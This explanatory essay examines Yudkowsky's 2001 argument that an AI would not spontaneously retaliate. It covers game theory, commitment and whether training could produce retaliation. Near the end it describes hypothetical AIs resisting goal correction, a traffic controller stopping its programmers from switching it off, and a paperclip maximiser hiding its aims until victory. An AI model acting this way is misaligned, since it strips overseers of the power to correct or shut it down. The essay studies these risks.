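# "Reinventing Retaliation": would an AI spontaneously strike back at its programmers?

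## What does "Reinventing Retaliation" argue?

"Reinventing Retaliation" is section 4.1 of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Eliezer Yudkowsky's book-length document on how to design an artificial intelligence that benefits people. It argues that the urge to hit back evolved in humans, and that intelligence alone would not give a machine the same urge. The section opens with the example of a punch in the nose. A human who is punched hits back, or holds back with an effort that other people admire. The blood races, adrenaline pumps and the hands close into fists, all without conscious attention. A young AI in the same position might only note that someone's fist had bumped into its nose. Retaliation here means harming someone because they harmed you. An AI could dodge a blow, defend itself or clear an obstacle out of the way without retaliating.

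Yudkowsky wrote the document at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky (2001) released a draft for open commentary on 18 April 2001, in a message titled *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, and version 1.0 followed on 15 June. On his homepage, he now disowns everything he wrote in 2001 or earlier, telling readers to treat it as the work of "a different person" with the same name. In an earlier wording of that notice, which a reader named Tiiba quoted on a discussion forum, he called most of his old writing "horrifically obsolete". A commenter in another forum thread, *cfai doc in siai faq*, said that coherent extrapolated volition had largely replaced the document's ideas. But *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by Yudkowsky (2004), updates the account of what a Friendly AI should aim at, which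 is not at issue here. The document's warning against treating AIs as people also still appears in his recent work. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, lists "thinking about AI as if it were human" as a trap. The homepage notice is therefore a poor guide to whether this particular argument is wrong.

A *supergoal* is something an agent values for itself. A *subgoal* is something it pursues only because it expects doing so to serve another goal. A commuter, for example, opens the car door to get in, gets in to drive to work, and drives to work to earn money. In Yudkowsky's scheme, a means gets its desirability from the end it serves, in proportion to the probability that it leads to that end. In his example, doing A scores 23.75 and not doing it scores 8.94, so the agent does A, and A's value is the difference,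 14.81. An event with an 83% chance of leading to A then has a value of 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29. If A loses value, so does the event, and if the event stops leading to A, it has no value.

A *Friendly AI* benefits humans and does not harm them, because that is its only supergoal. Everything else it pursues, including its own improvement, is a subgoal. A *seed AI* can understand and rewrite its own source code. A *complex functional adaptation* is a trait made of many parts that work together. Natural selection builds such traits over many generations, because a new part can spread only once the parts it depends on are reliably present. Yudkowsky writes that these traits do not appear spontaneously in source code. He counts human retaliation among them, including its sense of proportion, which leads people to answer a punch with a punch rather than a bullet.

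### The punch, link by link

Suppose first that the AI is an infant and knows nothing about social life. Its attention shifts to the unexpected bad event. The event might repeat, so the AI considers how to prevent that, and concludes that it had better not stand here next time. In a footnote Yudkowsky explains the choice by breaking the punch into a causal chain:

1. The human has some parent goal, which the AI does not know.
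2. That goal gives rise to a subgoal of causing punch-damage to the AI.
3. This in turn gives rise to a subgoal of punching the AI.
4. The human aims to put her fist at a certain position and velocity relative to the AI.
5. The fist sets off towards a point in space, and (5a) the AI's nose goes on occupying that point.
6. Fist and nose collide.
7. The AI suffers damage.

To prevent a repeat, the AI has to choose one link to change, the "key variable". The infant picks 5a because it can directly control the position of its own nose and does not know enough to model links 1 to 4, which lie inside the human's head. A more sophisticated AI sees that moving its nose will fail because the fist will follow. It instead picks whichever link it finds easiest to adjust.

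By this stage the AI has begun to explain human actions by what humans think. It guesses that the collision was no coincidence, that the human could foresee the damage, and that damage was the purpose. Its attention shifts from the fist to the motive, which gives it three ways to prevent the next punch: stop the collision, stop the human from deciding to punch, or stop the original motive, whatever it was, from recurring.

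An AI with some experience of people might also do what it usually does when a human action makes no sense to it, and ask about it. It might ask whether the punch was necessary for some reason, or whether it should be punching itself in the nose every so often. A helpful programmer explains that there is nothing good about being punched in the nose. The AI then politely asks the attacker to adjust their goal system so that they no longer value punching it. The request is comic, but it is a sensible way for a mind that sees goals as editable to try to change the early causes of the punch.

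None of this includes hitting back. A return punch can't change any link in the first punch's chain of cause and effect. It can only prevent another punch, by changing what the attacker expects to happen if he tries again, and an AI starting from scratch has no reason to consider those expectations. In itself, the return punch only harms a human, which the AI has no reason to want. Yudkowsky compares it to changing your shirt in response to a fire alarm, and says inventing the idea independently would take "incredible genius and lateral thinking".

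### What the AI would have to know

Part of the difficulty is that retaliation rests on ideas so familiar that humans don't notice them. For example, the AI has to realise that the human acted on purpose. Yudkowsky does not think this is a large step, since the results of what intelligent beings do often match their goals. Still, he sees a large gap between an AI noting that a result may have been intended and a human protesting, "Hey, you did that on purpose!"

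It is harder to see why the AI should think of itself as the target. Yudkowsky's example is an AI in training as a city's traffic controller. It understands that congestion is bad and that getting people to places on time is good. To reduce congestion it must model traffic well, which requires at least 512 GB of memory. A technophobe who hates the AI removes 1 GB, the closest equivalent to punching a person. The AI sees that this conflicts with its memory subgoal, and therefore with modelling traffic and reducing congestion. But it has no obvious way to tell that the attack was aimed at it rather than at its memory or the city's traffic control.

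Such a system will eventually sort its subgoals into those about the outside world and those about its own thinking, because the distinction is useful, but it need not matter more to the system than the distinction between memory and disk space. In the next section, on selfishness, Yudkowsky imagines someone pointing at a young AI and saying "Look at that!", and the AI turning around to see what is behind it. Human hostility is aimed at a person, and someone who really hates an enemy will obstruct all of that enemy's plans just to frustrate them. An AI with no notion of "the AI" as a single thing worth hating would find this baffling.

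Games might help an AI arrive at the idea of retaliation. In chess or tic-tac-toe, whatever one side wants is bad for the other, so each side has a reason to block the other's plans. Real life isn't always like that, since even bitter enemies agree that nuclear war is bad, but an AI could describe a quarrel well enough in the terms it learned from games. The breakthrough would be for the AI to see that it and a human attacker can be opponents in the same way as two chess players. Yudkowsky thinks humans are born with this perspective and build their idea of a self around it.

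### Tit for tat

That leaves the reason for hitting back, which is its effect on what others do later. People are less likely to hit someone who they think will hit back, and someone who lets a punch pass may collect more of them. The standard model for this is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Typical payoffs, with your points first, are these:

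| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, you score more by defecting whatever the other player does: 5 instead of 3 if they cooperate, and 1 instead of 0 if they defect. But if both players defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3. When the game is repeated, the threat of retaliation can make cooperation the higher-scoring choice. *Tit for tat*, a strategy that the political scientist Robert Axelrod and the biologist W. D. Hamilton made famous, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It therefore retaliates against a defection and forgives as soon as the other player cooperates again. Over ten rounds against tit for tat, a player who always defects scores 5 + 9 × 1 = 14, and a player who always cooperates scores 30.

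Retaliation works only if the other player responds to it. Against an opponent who defects no matter what, tit for tat scores 9 over ten rounds, one point fewer than constant defection. Yudkowsky likewise argues that the strategy does not succeed in isolation, and that an AI would have to understand that human attackers have a psychology that takes possible retaliation into account. He also quotes Michael M. Butler's remark that cooperation, on Axelrod's account, depends on rough parity between the players, and an AI could be far weaker or far stronger than the people around it.

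Knowing about tit for tat is enough, he writes, to suggest "Hey, maybe I should think about punching the attacker back!" but not enough to justify doing it. The AI would still have to ask whether a return punch would deter this attacker or onlookers, and whether any of that would serve its own supergoals. A human may punch back by reflex without ever asking. A return punch also differs from defection in the game. In the table, meeting defection with defection immediately earns 1 point where cooperation would have earned 0, but a return punch earns nothing immediately, and its value depends entirely on what other people do afterwards.

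Yudkowsky thinks that for an AI, the harms of retaliating would usually outweigh the benefits. People who saw a machine hit a human back would see a dangerous machine rather than a fair exchange, and would call for someone to kill it. An AI could know enough game theory to play tit for tat but not know what a double standard is, and so fail to foresee how much trouble retaliating would cause it. He would therefore give a Friendly AI an *injunction*, a rule it follows even when breaking it seems better at the time. His everyday example is a traveller who always leaves for the airport thirty minutes early, whether or not they expect delays. The rule here is not to attack a human even if it looks like a good idea at the time. Apart from the rule, a Friendly AI would regard harm to an unconsenting human as undesirable in itself.

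Such an AI instead dodges faster or asks the programmers for help. In a footnote, Yudkowsky imagines the programmers waiting until the crowd has seen that the AI is too Friendly to retaliate, after which one of them hits the attacker on its behalf. He reasons that this deters just as well, and that the double standard doesn't apply when a human throws the punch. He therefore accepts deterrence but doubts that the AI is the right party to provide it.

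### How much this claims

Yudkowsky's answer to whether the AI would punch back is "Perhaps and perhaps not". He rules out only that it would do so by instinct. A young AI might *choose* to retaliate if it reasoned that doing so served its goals, but it would not feel the need to. After the first punch, the AI would need some extended conversations with its programmers about evolutionary psychology. When punched a second time, it could retrace the reasoning in a tenth or a hundredth of a second and choose whichever response served its goals, whether retaliation or a rebuke. He also discusses whether a mature AI would then turn this reasoning into a reflex.

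He also did not expect a real AI to start from nothing, since it would have read many times on the Internet that humans punch back. The thought experiment therefore does not show that AIs will refrain from retaliating. But the long list of things an AI would have to discover does show how complex the human reflex is, which is good support for the view that intelligence alone does not produce the urge to retaliate.

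He chose retaliation as his example because it is easy to explain and to recognise as a human trait, though retaliation itself hardly interested him. He meant it to stand for anything else that "only a human would want". In his view, a Friendly seed AI can and should exist without ever retaliating against anyone.

Summaries tend to omit these limits. For example, the wiki entry *Creating Friendly AI* has included the claim that retaliation "would not exist in AI unless explicitly programmed in". That is true at most of the instinct to retaliate, because according to Yudkowsky, an AI could also work out retaliation for itself, or learn it from a teacher or from its reading.

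The attacker in "Reinventing Retaliation" is a technophobe from outside the project, not one of the programmers. The programmers help the AI by explaining the world to it and, in the footnote, fighting on its side. In the traffic example they rewrite the AI throughout, and Yudkowsky states that their actions are desirable from the AI's perspective because they make its thinking more efficient, and better thinking means fewer traffic jams. The technophobe and the programmers both tamper with the AI's internals, and the AI judges both by the likely effect on traffic, so it does not treat being altered as an injury in itself.

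That approval depends on what the AI expects the changes to do. Yudkowsky notes in his glossary that an AI that considers its supergoals correct by definition has a motive to resist any attempt to change them. Such an AI could resist its programmers without retaliating against them. Much of the rest of his document is about designing goals that an AI regards as open to correction.

### Rebellion and the adversarial attitude

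Section 4.4, a short section titled "Anthropomorphic Political Rebellion is Absurdity", addresses the idea of an AI turning on its makers. Anthropomorphic thinking attributes specifically human traits to minds in general. Yudkowsky, who had called such rebellion "just plain silly" in the April draft, objects to the hidden, burning resentment that the word implies. Unlike an AI, humans have ancestors for whom tribal politics helped decide, over millions of years, who got the food and the best mates. Humans therefore evolved emotions that detect exploitation, resent it, resent low status, and look for a chance to overthrow the chief, or rather to take the chief's place.

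Yudkowsky still allows that an AI whose Friendliness has failed might do things that humanity would consider hostile, and might even try to exterminate humanity. But he considers it "guaranteed" that the AI will not make self-justifying speeches about how humans have had their time and are now as obsolete as the dinosaur, which he says only "Evil Hollywood AIs" do.

Section 4.3 gives the reasoning behind this unusually flat prediction. In its example, four equally able people compete to become chief of a tribe. One says openly that he wants the perks. Another makes a modest and accurate case for herself, a third lies about her merits, and the fourth honestly but wrongly believes that he would serve the tribe far better than his rivals. The fourth wins the most support, because his listeners have evolved to catch lies and he is not lying. Over generations, this kind of selection produces creatures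 that sincerely believe in their own good motives and say so. Without that history, Yudkowsky argues, an AI's beliefs are about as likely to favour a tadpole in a puddle as the AI itself. The prediction depends on that premise, because a machine that had picked up human habits of speech from another source could make the same speech without having evolved.

A footnote to the traffic example describes the kind of danger he did take seriously. A traffic controller that treats smooth traffic as good in itself, with no higher goal behind it, might start running over pedestrians to increase speeds. It would be an ordinary traffic controller "to whom it has never occurred that running over pedestrians is bad", with no ill will toward them.

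Section 4.7 defines the *adversarial attitude* as the set of beliefs that leads people to expect AIs to behave in a human and hostile way, and so to worry about what they would worry about in a person they suspected of planning betrayal. People with this attitude look for a resentful machine and overlook one that fails without malice. Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with stories about wishes. A djinn resents its orders and deliberately twists their wording. A golem means no harm, but it digs a ditch ten miles long because nobody told it to stop and it did not understand what its master wanted. He thought that most talk of AIs misreading their instructions imagined the AI as a djinn.

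He thought that designers who think this way pile up safeguards against problems that would arise only long after the AI had started to go wrong. As he put it, "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost." He wanted programmers to aim for what he called unity of will, where the AI arrives at the same wishes as an idealised, altruistic human would and has nothing to rebel against. He still wanted safeguards, because stray radiation can flip a bit in memory and programmers make errors. A Friendly AI should see these risks as clearly as its makers do and help to build the protection. But that help is most useful when the design has already succeeded. If the programmers got the goals wrong at the start, the AI may not want to help them, even if it feels no resentment.

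## Would an AI that understood retaliation make it a reflex?

Yudkowsky accepts that a seed AI, which can rewrite its own code, could give itself a reflex for instant retaliation. Once the AI had worked out that hitting back sometimes serves its goals, the reflex would save it from repeating that reasoning. But in the second half of section 4.1, he argues that the AI would not want such a reflex. He contrasts a *retaliation instinct*, a built-in reflex to hit back without weighing the consequences, with a *retaliation logic*, under which an agent hits back only when its reasoning shows that this serves its goals.

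### Why humans have the instinct

Evolution could not have produced the logic of retaliation before the instinct, because the instinct is far older than general intelligence. Selection also works piece by piece, and a fragment of an explanation isn't useful by itself the way a piece of behaviour can be. Yudkowsky imagines what genes would store if they could store knowledge. The simplest entry would be "Punching back is good". A longer one would add that punching back makes future punches less likely, and a still longer one that it does so by changing how others behave. The full version would explain that people who see you punch back expect you to do it again, and so hold off. Selection would reach the shortest entry first, which contains none of the reasons. As far as he knows, nobody has ever found genes that store abstract knowledge.

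He also thinks the instinct is the more useful of the two for humans. The brain has about a hundred trillion synapses working in parallel, but each runs at only about 200 steps a second. In half a second, the brain can take only about 100 steps one after another, so it needs to have its reactions ready in advance. A 2 GHz processor can take a billion steps in the same time.

An AI on such hardware needs very little computation to retrace an argument it has already checked, compared with steering a fist or thinking up a good rebuke. Yudkowsky guesses that a reflex would make the whole response 0.01% faster, or perhaps 1%. In a footnote, he adds that this holds only if the AI takes the extra step once, since a step repeated many times in a loop can take a lot of computing time.

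In return for that small gain, the AI would lose sensitivity to context, so it would sometimes retaliate where it would now reason that it shouldn't. Turning retaliation into a supergoal would have the same drawback. The AI has to judge either change by its current goals, and by those goals the altered AI would make worse decisions. Yudkowsky concludes that the AI will "almost certainly" leave retaliation dependent on its existing supergoals.

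### A thousand attacks

Suppose an AI expects 1,000 attacks. In 990 of them, hitting back gains 1 point by the AI's present goals, because it discourages later attacks. In the other 10, hitting back loses 500 points, perhaps because the attacker is a confused child or because onlookers demand the AI's destruction. Suppose also that the extra speed of a reflex makes each useful retaliation worth 1% more, the top of Yudkowsky's range.

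| | 990 useful cases | 10 disastrous cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reflex** | 990 × 1.01 = 999.9 | 10 × −500 = −5,000 | −4,000.1 |
| **Logic** | 990 × 1 = 990 | 0 (the AI holds back) | 990 |

Speed adds only 9.9 points in total, so the reflex would win only if the loss in each of the ten bad cases were less than 0.99 points, which is too small to count as a disaster. The result depends much less on the exact speed of the hardware than on the size of the rare losses.

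The result does depend on the AI recognising the bad cases. If it misses two of the ten, 990 of its 992 retaliations are still right, but its total falls to 990 − 1,000 = −10, which is worse than the 0 it would score by never retaliating. This is a good reason for the injunction against attacking humans that Yudkowsky recommends. He defines an *ethical injunction* as a rule without exceptions, suited to cases where the agent is more likely to break it by mistake than correctly. When a mistake loses this much more than a correct retaliation gains, a much smaller risk of error is enough to justify the rule.

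### The conversation with "Somebody"

Yudkowsky discusses all this at length because he wants to end a conversation he keeps having. He writes it as a dialogue with "Somebody" and leaves blanks in square brackets, because retaliation is only one of the things that could fill them.

A questioner asks what happens if the AI decides to do something that only a human would want. Yudkowsky answers that the human desire is a complex adaptation, which will not appear in source code on its own. The questioner replies that everyone needs to do this thing, so the AI will too. Yudkowsky grants that it may sometimes be useful, but says that doing something when it is useful differs from having an independent desire to do it. The questioner notices only the concession and starts to worry about a situation in which the behaviour would be catastrophic. Yudkowsky says a Friendly AI would not do it in that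 situation. Finally, the questioner argues that the AI will give itself an instinct because an instinct is faster.

An AI that sometimes found retaliation useful would not necessarily want it for its own sake. A commuter who drives to the office to earn money stops driving there once the firm has closed. Yudkowsky answers the efficiency argument by saying that Somebody fears the instinct because it would run in the wrong circumstances, and that a Friendly AI would reject it for the same reason. That answer works only for an AI whose present goals count the catastrophe as bad. An AI with other goals would also be reluctant to add a reflex that interfered with them, but a reflex that harmed people might not interfere with its goals.

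### What a reflex can do that a calculation cannot

In the example above, the thousand attacks happen no matter what the AI is like. But real attackers choose their victims, and a reputation for hitting back can deter them. This gives the reflex an advantage unrelated to speed.

The advantage comes from *commitment*, which means being bound, in a way others can see, to carry out a threat or promise even when doing so is no longer in one's interest. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) gives the example of a buyer who wants a $20,000 house for $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. The seller now has to accept that price or lose the sale, so the buyer has gained by giving up some of his freedom.

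Threats raise the same problem. Someone who threatens an act that would also hurt himself has no reason to go through with it once the threat has failed, and his opponent can see that. Schelling therefore advises leaving as little room as possible for judgment about whether to carry out the threat. He writes that it may be "perfectly rational to wish oneself not altogether rational". Yudkowsky counts flexibility as the great merit of a retaliation logic, but it makes this kind of threat less credible.

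A single encounter with no witnesses shows why. Let the payoffs be these:

| | Attacker | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| **No attack** | 0 | 0 |
| **Attack, and the agent does not hit back** | 2 | −3 |
| **Attack, and the agent hits back** | −3 | −4 |

Hitting back after an attack would lower the agent's score from −3 to −4. An agent that retaliates only when doing so raises its score won't hit back, and an attacker who knows this will attack and gain 2. If the attacker knows instead that the agent always hits back, he can expect to lose 3 by attacking, so he stays away and the agent scores 0 rather than −3.

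The gap narrows when the two expect to meet again. A calculating agent may then hit back as well, because a reputation for doing so is worth more than the 1 point it loses by retaliating. Yudkowsky's retaliation logic can take this into account. But a reputation isn't always at stake, and an attacker who understands the agent can wait until retaliating would leave the agent worse off.

Several writers have explained human anger as a commitment of this kind. Schelling noted in passing that a threatener might pretend to want revenge enough to accept the harm of carrying out the threat, an option he thought "most readily available to the truly revengeful". The economist Jack Hirshleifer stated the wider idea in the title of his paper *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*. *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, by the economist Robert Frank (1987), modelled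 how people could come to have tastes that bind them to actions they will later find unattractive. Frank developed the theory in his book *Passions Within Reason* (1988). *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012) summarises it this way: anger makes people punish a cheat even when doing so leaves them worse off, so others are less likely to cheat them.

In *How the Mind Works*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (1997) compares this kind of anger to the Doomsday Machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, a network of buried nuclear bombs that goes off automatically if anyone attacks. Such a reflex can be very expensive when deterrence fails. Pinker cites Frank's observation that Britain could have given every Falkland Islander a Scottish castle and a lifetime pension for what it spent retaking the islands from Argentina in 1982.

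*The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) describes an experiment on whether anger makes threats more believable. One player proposed how to split a dollar, and the other could accept the offer or destroy the whole sum. Before making an offer, the proposer received a written demand and a short video of an actress posing as the other player. When she demanded 70%, proposers offered more if she looked angry than if her face was neutral. When she demanded half, a threat people would believe anyway, her expression made no difference. The experiment supports the claim that people treat anger as a sign of commitment, at least when a dollar is at stake, but it doesn't settle whether anger evolved to signal commitment. Collins, who admires Frank's book, also objects that rational calculation can sometimes replace emotion as a source of commitment, since people behave well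 when they expect others to find out.

Yudkowsky recognised a similar advantage in friendship. In section 4.2.3 he writes that true friends stick together even when it does not immediately benefit them, and he suspects that evolution favoured this partly because people prefer such friends to "fair weather" ones. Observers can often tell the two apart, so a person who is loyal regardless of the circumstances attracts more allies. By the same reasoning, people should be less likely to attack someone who takes revenge regardless of the circumstances. In section 4.1 Yudkowsky says that retaliation evolved because it changes how others behave, but he treats deterrence as a benefit for the AI to estimate case by case and does not consider that being predictable might itself deter.

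### How far the objection reaches

An AI would not need anger to adopt a policy of always retaliating. Before an attack, it could compare the 0 it would score as a known retaliator with the −3 it would score otherwise, and install the reflex because doing so served its existing goals. Retaliation would still be a subgoal. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's claim that the AI would not want revenge for its own sake, but it undermines his claim that the AI would almost certainly go on deciding each case separately. He comes close to this point in a footnote about dieting, where he wonders how much of a decision's benefit comes from "simply being the sort of person who would make it".

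A policy deters only people who know about it and believe it. Suppose 100 people would each attack if they expected to gain by it. In the example above, the calculating agent loses 300 points to them. An agent with a well-known reflex loses nothing, but one with a secret reflex loses 400, because all 100 people attack and it loses another 100 points by hitting back. The plot of *Dr. Strangelove* depends on this mistake, since the Soviets had built their machine but not yet announced it.

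Humans show anger involuntarily. Pinker guesses that emotions are tied to flushing, trembling and other bodily reactions because these are hard to fake, though he says the theory is unproven. A machine would need another way to convince people that it would retaliate. It might publish its code, but a technophobe who pulls out a memory module probably hasn't read it. An AI that can rewrite itself also has trouble proving that it won't remove the reflex as soon as the reflex becomes a disadvantage.

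Some people will attack regardless. If 10 of the 100 do, the total loss with the well-known reflex is 40 points, still much better than 300. But if one of those ten retaliations goes wrong and adds a loss of 500, the total rises to 540. Whether a reflex is worth having depends on how many attackers it deters and how bad its mistakes are, and neither section 4.1 nor the theory of commitment can provide those numbers for an AI.

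The question is simpler for a Friendly AI, because its injunction rules out attacking humans. That injunction also ignores context, so Yudkowsky does accept that inflexible rules can be worth having despite their drawbacks, though he wants them to restrain the AI. An AI without such an injunction might still have good reason to give itself a retaliation reflex if its attackers could inspect its code.

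### Does an AI have to be treated well?

In Section 4.2.3, Yudkowsky argues that treating AIs well is not the only safe way to build them, even if people are kind to those who are kind to them. He separates two things that human friendship combines.

Alliance for mutual benefit gives any intelligent agent a reason to stay on good terms with others who have something it wants or who could hurt it. This applies to a Friendly AI, to an AI whose goal is to build a 200-foot cheesecake, and even to one that ultimately wants to exterminate humanity. Good treatment would make a difference to such an AI only while it remained roughly humanity's equal, because it would lose this reason once it no longer needed people or had to fear them.

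The other is loyalty that lasts after it stops being useful. Such loyalty does not follow from other goals, so programmers would have to build it in. They could try to build an AI that stays friendly forever only if people were kind to it while it was weak. Yudkowsky sees no reason why that would be easier than building one that is friendly unconditionally, and it adds risks. An AI that saw humans only as former partners might "pension us off" with 1% of the galaxy and keep the rest. He therefore does not rely on good treatment to make a powerful AI safe or expect bad treatment to leave it with a grudge.

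### Harm without retaliation

An AI with no grudge can still have a reason to act against people. Suppose an AI traffic controller expects to prevent 1,000 traffic jams if it keeps running and none if its programmers switch it off. If it values only preventing jams, stopping the programmers is worth up to 1,000 prevented jams to it. This is true even if they have never harmed it or meant it any harm, and its reason to act against them would disappear once they could no longer switch it off. The controller would be acting to protect its plans from a future shutdown, whereas retaliation is a response to what someone has already done.

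In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AIs with very different goals would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, because both help with almost any goal. This tendency of different goals to lead to the same means is called *instrumental convergence*. Yudkowsky had already described an example in the 2001 book, a sceptic's scenario in which an AI asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, turns the solar system into computing hardware and wipes out humanity in the process.

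Yudkowsky later made the point more directly, writing that "an AI doesn't need to specifically hate you to hurt you" in a list of claims that the economist Bryan Caplan answered on his blog in March 2016. His example was a paperclip maximiser, an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which could use the atoms in human bodies to make more.

Caplan agreed with that claim but didn't think it justified Yudkowsky's alarm. He doubted that AIs would gain abilities very quickly, and he called "not automatically nice" a flimsy reason to worry, since no creature is automatically nice. A reader's comment on the post quoted the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who expects very intelligent AIs to be interested mainly in one another and to leave humans alone, much as humans leave most ants alone. Another reader, Mark Bahner, replied that humans might threaten an AI's existence.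 Programmers differ from ants in this important respect, because they can switch an AI off.

None of this requires an instinct to retaliate, so it doesn't affect Yudkowsky's argument that an AI would not develop one by itself. But programmers could still be in danger if their AI has a reason to stop them. The absence of anger might even make the danger harder to see. An agent that hopes to deter attacks has to let people know that it will hit back, whereas Yudkowsky's paperclip maximiser would persuade its programmers that it was friendly and hide its real aims until it was nearly certain to win.

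## Can training give an AI retaliation that nobody designed?

Yudkowsky's argument depends on the premise that complex functional adaptations do not appear in source code by themselves. He had in mind a program that people would write and that would later rewrite itself. Developers now produce AI systems mainly by training, in which a fairly short program adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the system's output scores well. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line, so retaliation could be absent from the source code and still appear in the trained system. It could arise by trial and error, if hitting back scored well during training, or by imitation, if the system learned from people who hit back.

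### Selection and trial and error

In one version of the conversation with "Somebody", the questioner says that only evolution can build AIs, so they will end up with human instincts. Yudkowsky replies that he doesn't plan to use evolution, and that even if he did, getting a particular human instinct would mean "exactly duplicating" the selection pressure behind it. In his FAQ, he says a little more mildly that programmers would probably need substantial effort to set up a similar pressure. To produce the self-serving beliefs he describes in would-be tribal chiefs, they would have to supply chances to cooperate and compete, chances to lie, and something like a face that gives liars away, which he thought could not happen by accident.

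He also describes AIs that evolve by playing chess. They would acquire an instinct for protecting their pawns but not their own memory, because selection builds only what the contest rewards and nothing in the contest threatens their memory.

Retaliation can emerge in a much simpler contest than self-serving beliefs require. In *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Axelrod (1987) bred strategies with a genetic algorithm, a program that copies, recombines and mutates the candidates that do well. Each strategy was a string of 70 letters, all C for cooperate or D for defect. Of these, 64 set the move to make after each possible history of the last three rounds, and the other six gave an imaginary history to use at the start of the game. There are 2^70 such strings, or about 10^21.

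Axelrod began with 20 random strings. Each played games of 151 moves against eight programs that represented the entrants in his earlier computer tournament. A string with an average score got one mating, a string one standard deviation above average got two, and a string one standard deviation below got none. Offspring mixed their parents' letters, with an occasional random change. He ran the process for 50 generations and repeated the experiment 40 times.

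Each run tried at most 1,000 of the 10^21 possible strings, yet the typical evolved strategy did as well as tit for tat, which had won the tournament. The evolved strategies made the same choice as tit for tat 95% of the time. Most of them defected when the other player defected without provocation, and went back to cooperating once the other player did. In 11 of the 40 runs, the population did substantially better than tit for tat. Its members defected first, used the other player's reaction to identify an opponent they could exploit, and established cooperation with most of the others.

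People had written the eight programs that the strings played against, which may have helped the strings. In ten more runs, Axelrod made the strings play only one another. Cooperation collapsed at first because few players responded to what the others did, and defecting scores best against an unresponsive player. After ten or twenty generations, strings that returned cooperation began to spread. They did well with each other, and constant defectors could not exploit them for long. This fits Yudkowsky's remark that tit for tat succeeds only among players who take their opponent's behaviour into account.

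In a footnote, Yudkowsky says that reinventing Axelrod's tournament and seeing how it applies to human evolution would be "an act of tremendous genius". But the strings needed no such insight. None of them modelled an opponent's expectations or worked out why hitting back helped, and selection kept the ones that hit back. Yudkowsky gives the same explanation for the human reflex, which he thinks evolved without any stored reasons, so the experiment supports his account of where the reflex comes from. It also weakens his reply to the evolution objection, because a score and repeated meetings with responsive opponents were enough to produce retaliation without recreating the human past.

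Tit for tat is far simpler than human retaliation. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (2026) explains that a player needs only one bit of memory to use it, and that players with no memory can sustain only mutual defection. Players must also care enough about later rounds for cooperation to last. With the payoffs used earlier, a player who defects once against tit for tat and then cooperates gets 5 and 0 over two rounds, instead of 3 and 3. If a point in the next round is worth δ points now, defecting is no better than cooperating when 3 + 3δ is at least 5, so δ must be at least 2/3. Against *grim trigger*, a strategy that answers a single defection by defecting forever, a δ of 1/2 is enough because the punishment is harsher. Neither strategy has the anger or the sense of proportion that Yudkowsky counted as part of the human adaptation.

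Modern systems learn by a different kind of trial and error, called reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts an agent's behaviour towards whatever earns more reward. Simple learners of this kind often end up defecting in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2018), Jakob Foerster and colleagues got pairs of agents to learn tit for tat by making each one account for how its behaviour would affect what the other learned.

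Their method relied on a built-in assumption about how the opponent learns. Weis, Wołczyk and Nasser (2026) dropped that assumption in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. They trained sequence models, a family that includes language models, against varied opponents. The agents learned to adapt to an opponent during play, which left them open to extortion. Each then had a reason to pressure the other, and they learned to cooperate as a result of this mutual pressure.

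Even very short-sighted learners can develop retaliation that nobody designed. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) simulated 2,500 agents. Each agent had one chance of cooperating after the other player cooperated and another after the other player defected. An agent that cooperated lost half a point and gave the other player one point. At every step, each agent shifted both chances in the direction that raised its own payoff fastest.

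Agents that all learned at the same rate ended up always defecting, but when their rates varied widely around the same average, they settled on generous tit for tat, which nearly always returns cooperation and forgives just under half of all defections. In both populations, agents first went through a stage of forgiving only 0.1% of defections, the lowest value the simulation allowed. Slow learners in the mixed population still tended strongly to return cooperation at that stage, which made cooperating worthwhile for the rest.

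Whether training produces retaliation depends on what it rewards. An AI that repeatedly practises bargaining with the same partners might learn to retaliate even if its developers never thought about retaliation, whereas one that practises only solitary tasks, such as proving theorems, has no opponent to deter.

Retaliation learned this way could also be more instinctive than reasoned. Yudkowsky argued that an AI choosing for itself would keep checking whether retaliation served its goals, but training does not give the AI that choice. He writes that evolution "destroys any kind of context-sensitivity" that the performance measure doesn't test. Suppose every attacker in training backs off when hit. An agent that hits back automatically then scores as well as one that first checks whether hitting back would help. The difference appears only later, in a case training didn't cover, such as an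 attack by a confused child.

### What human text supplies

A *large language model* is an AI system trained first to predict human text and then to act as an assistant or agent. In the first stage, the model is given a passage and assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's weights to make the actual continuation more likely, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. In many stories, a character who is punched punches back, so a model that predicts stories well must assign a substantial probability to retaliation. In the second stage, developers change how the model behaves, for example by rewarding helpful answers.

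Yudkowsky partly foresaw this. He thought a seed AI was unlikely to invent retaliation independently because it would already have read "thousands, if not millions, of hints" on the Internet that humans punch back. In a footnote, he added that "a fairly stupid AI" might quickly retrieve the answer from its memories of human literature. He considered such an AI dangerous because it would have little sense of context. It might try to strangle its attacker, or burst into tears and accuse the attacker of not loving it any more. An AI would probably have to be more intelligent than any human to punch back for the right reasons from a blank slate.

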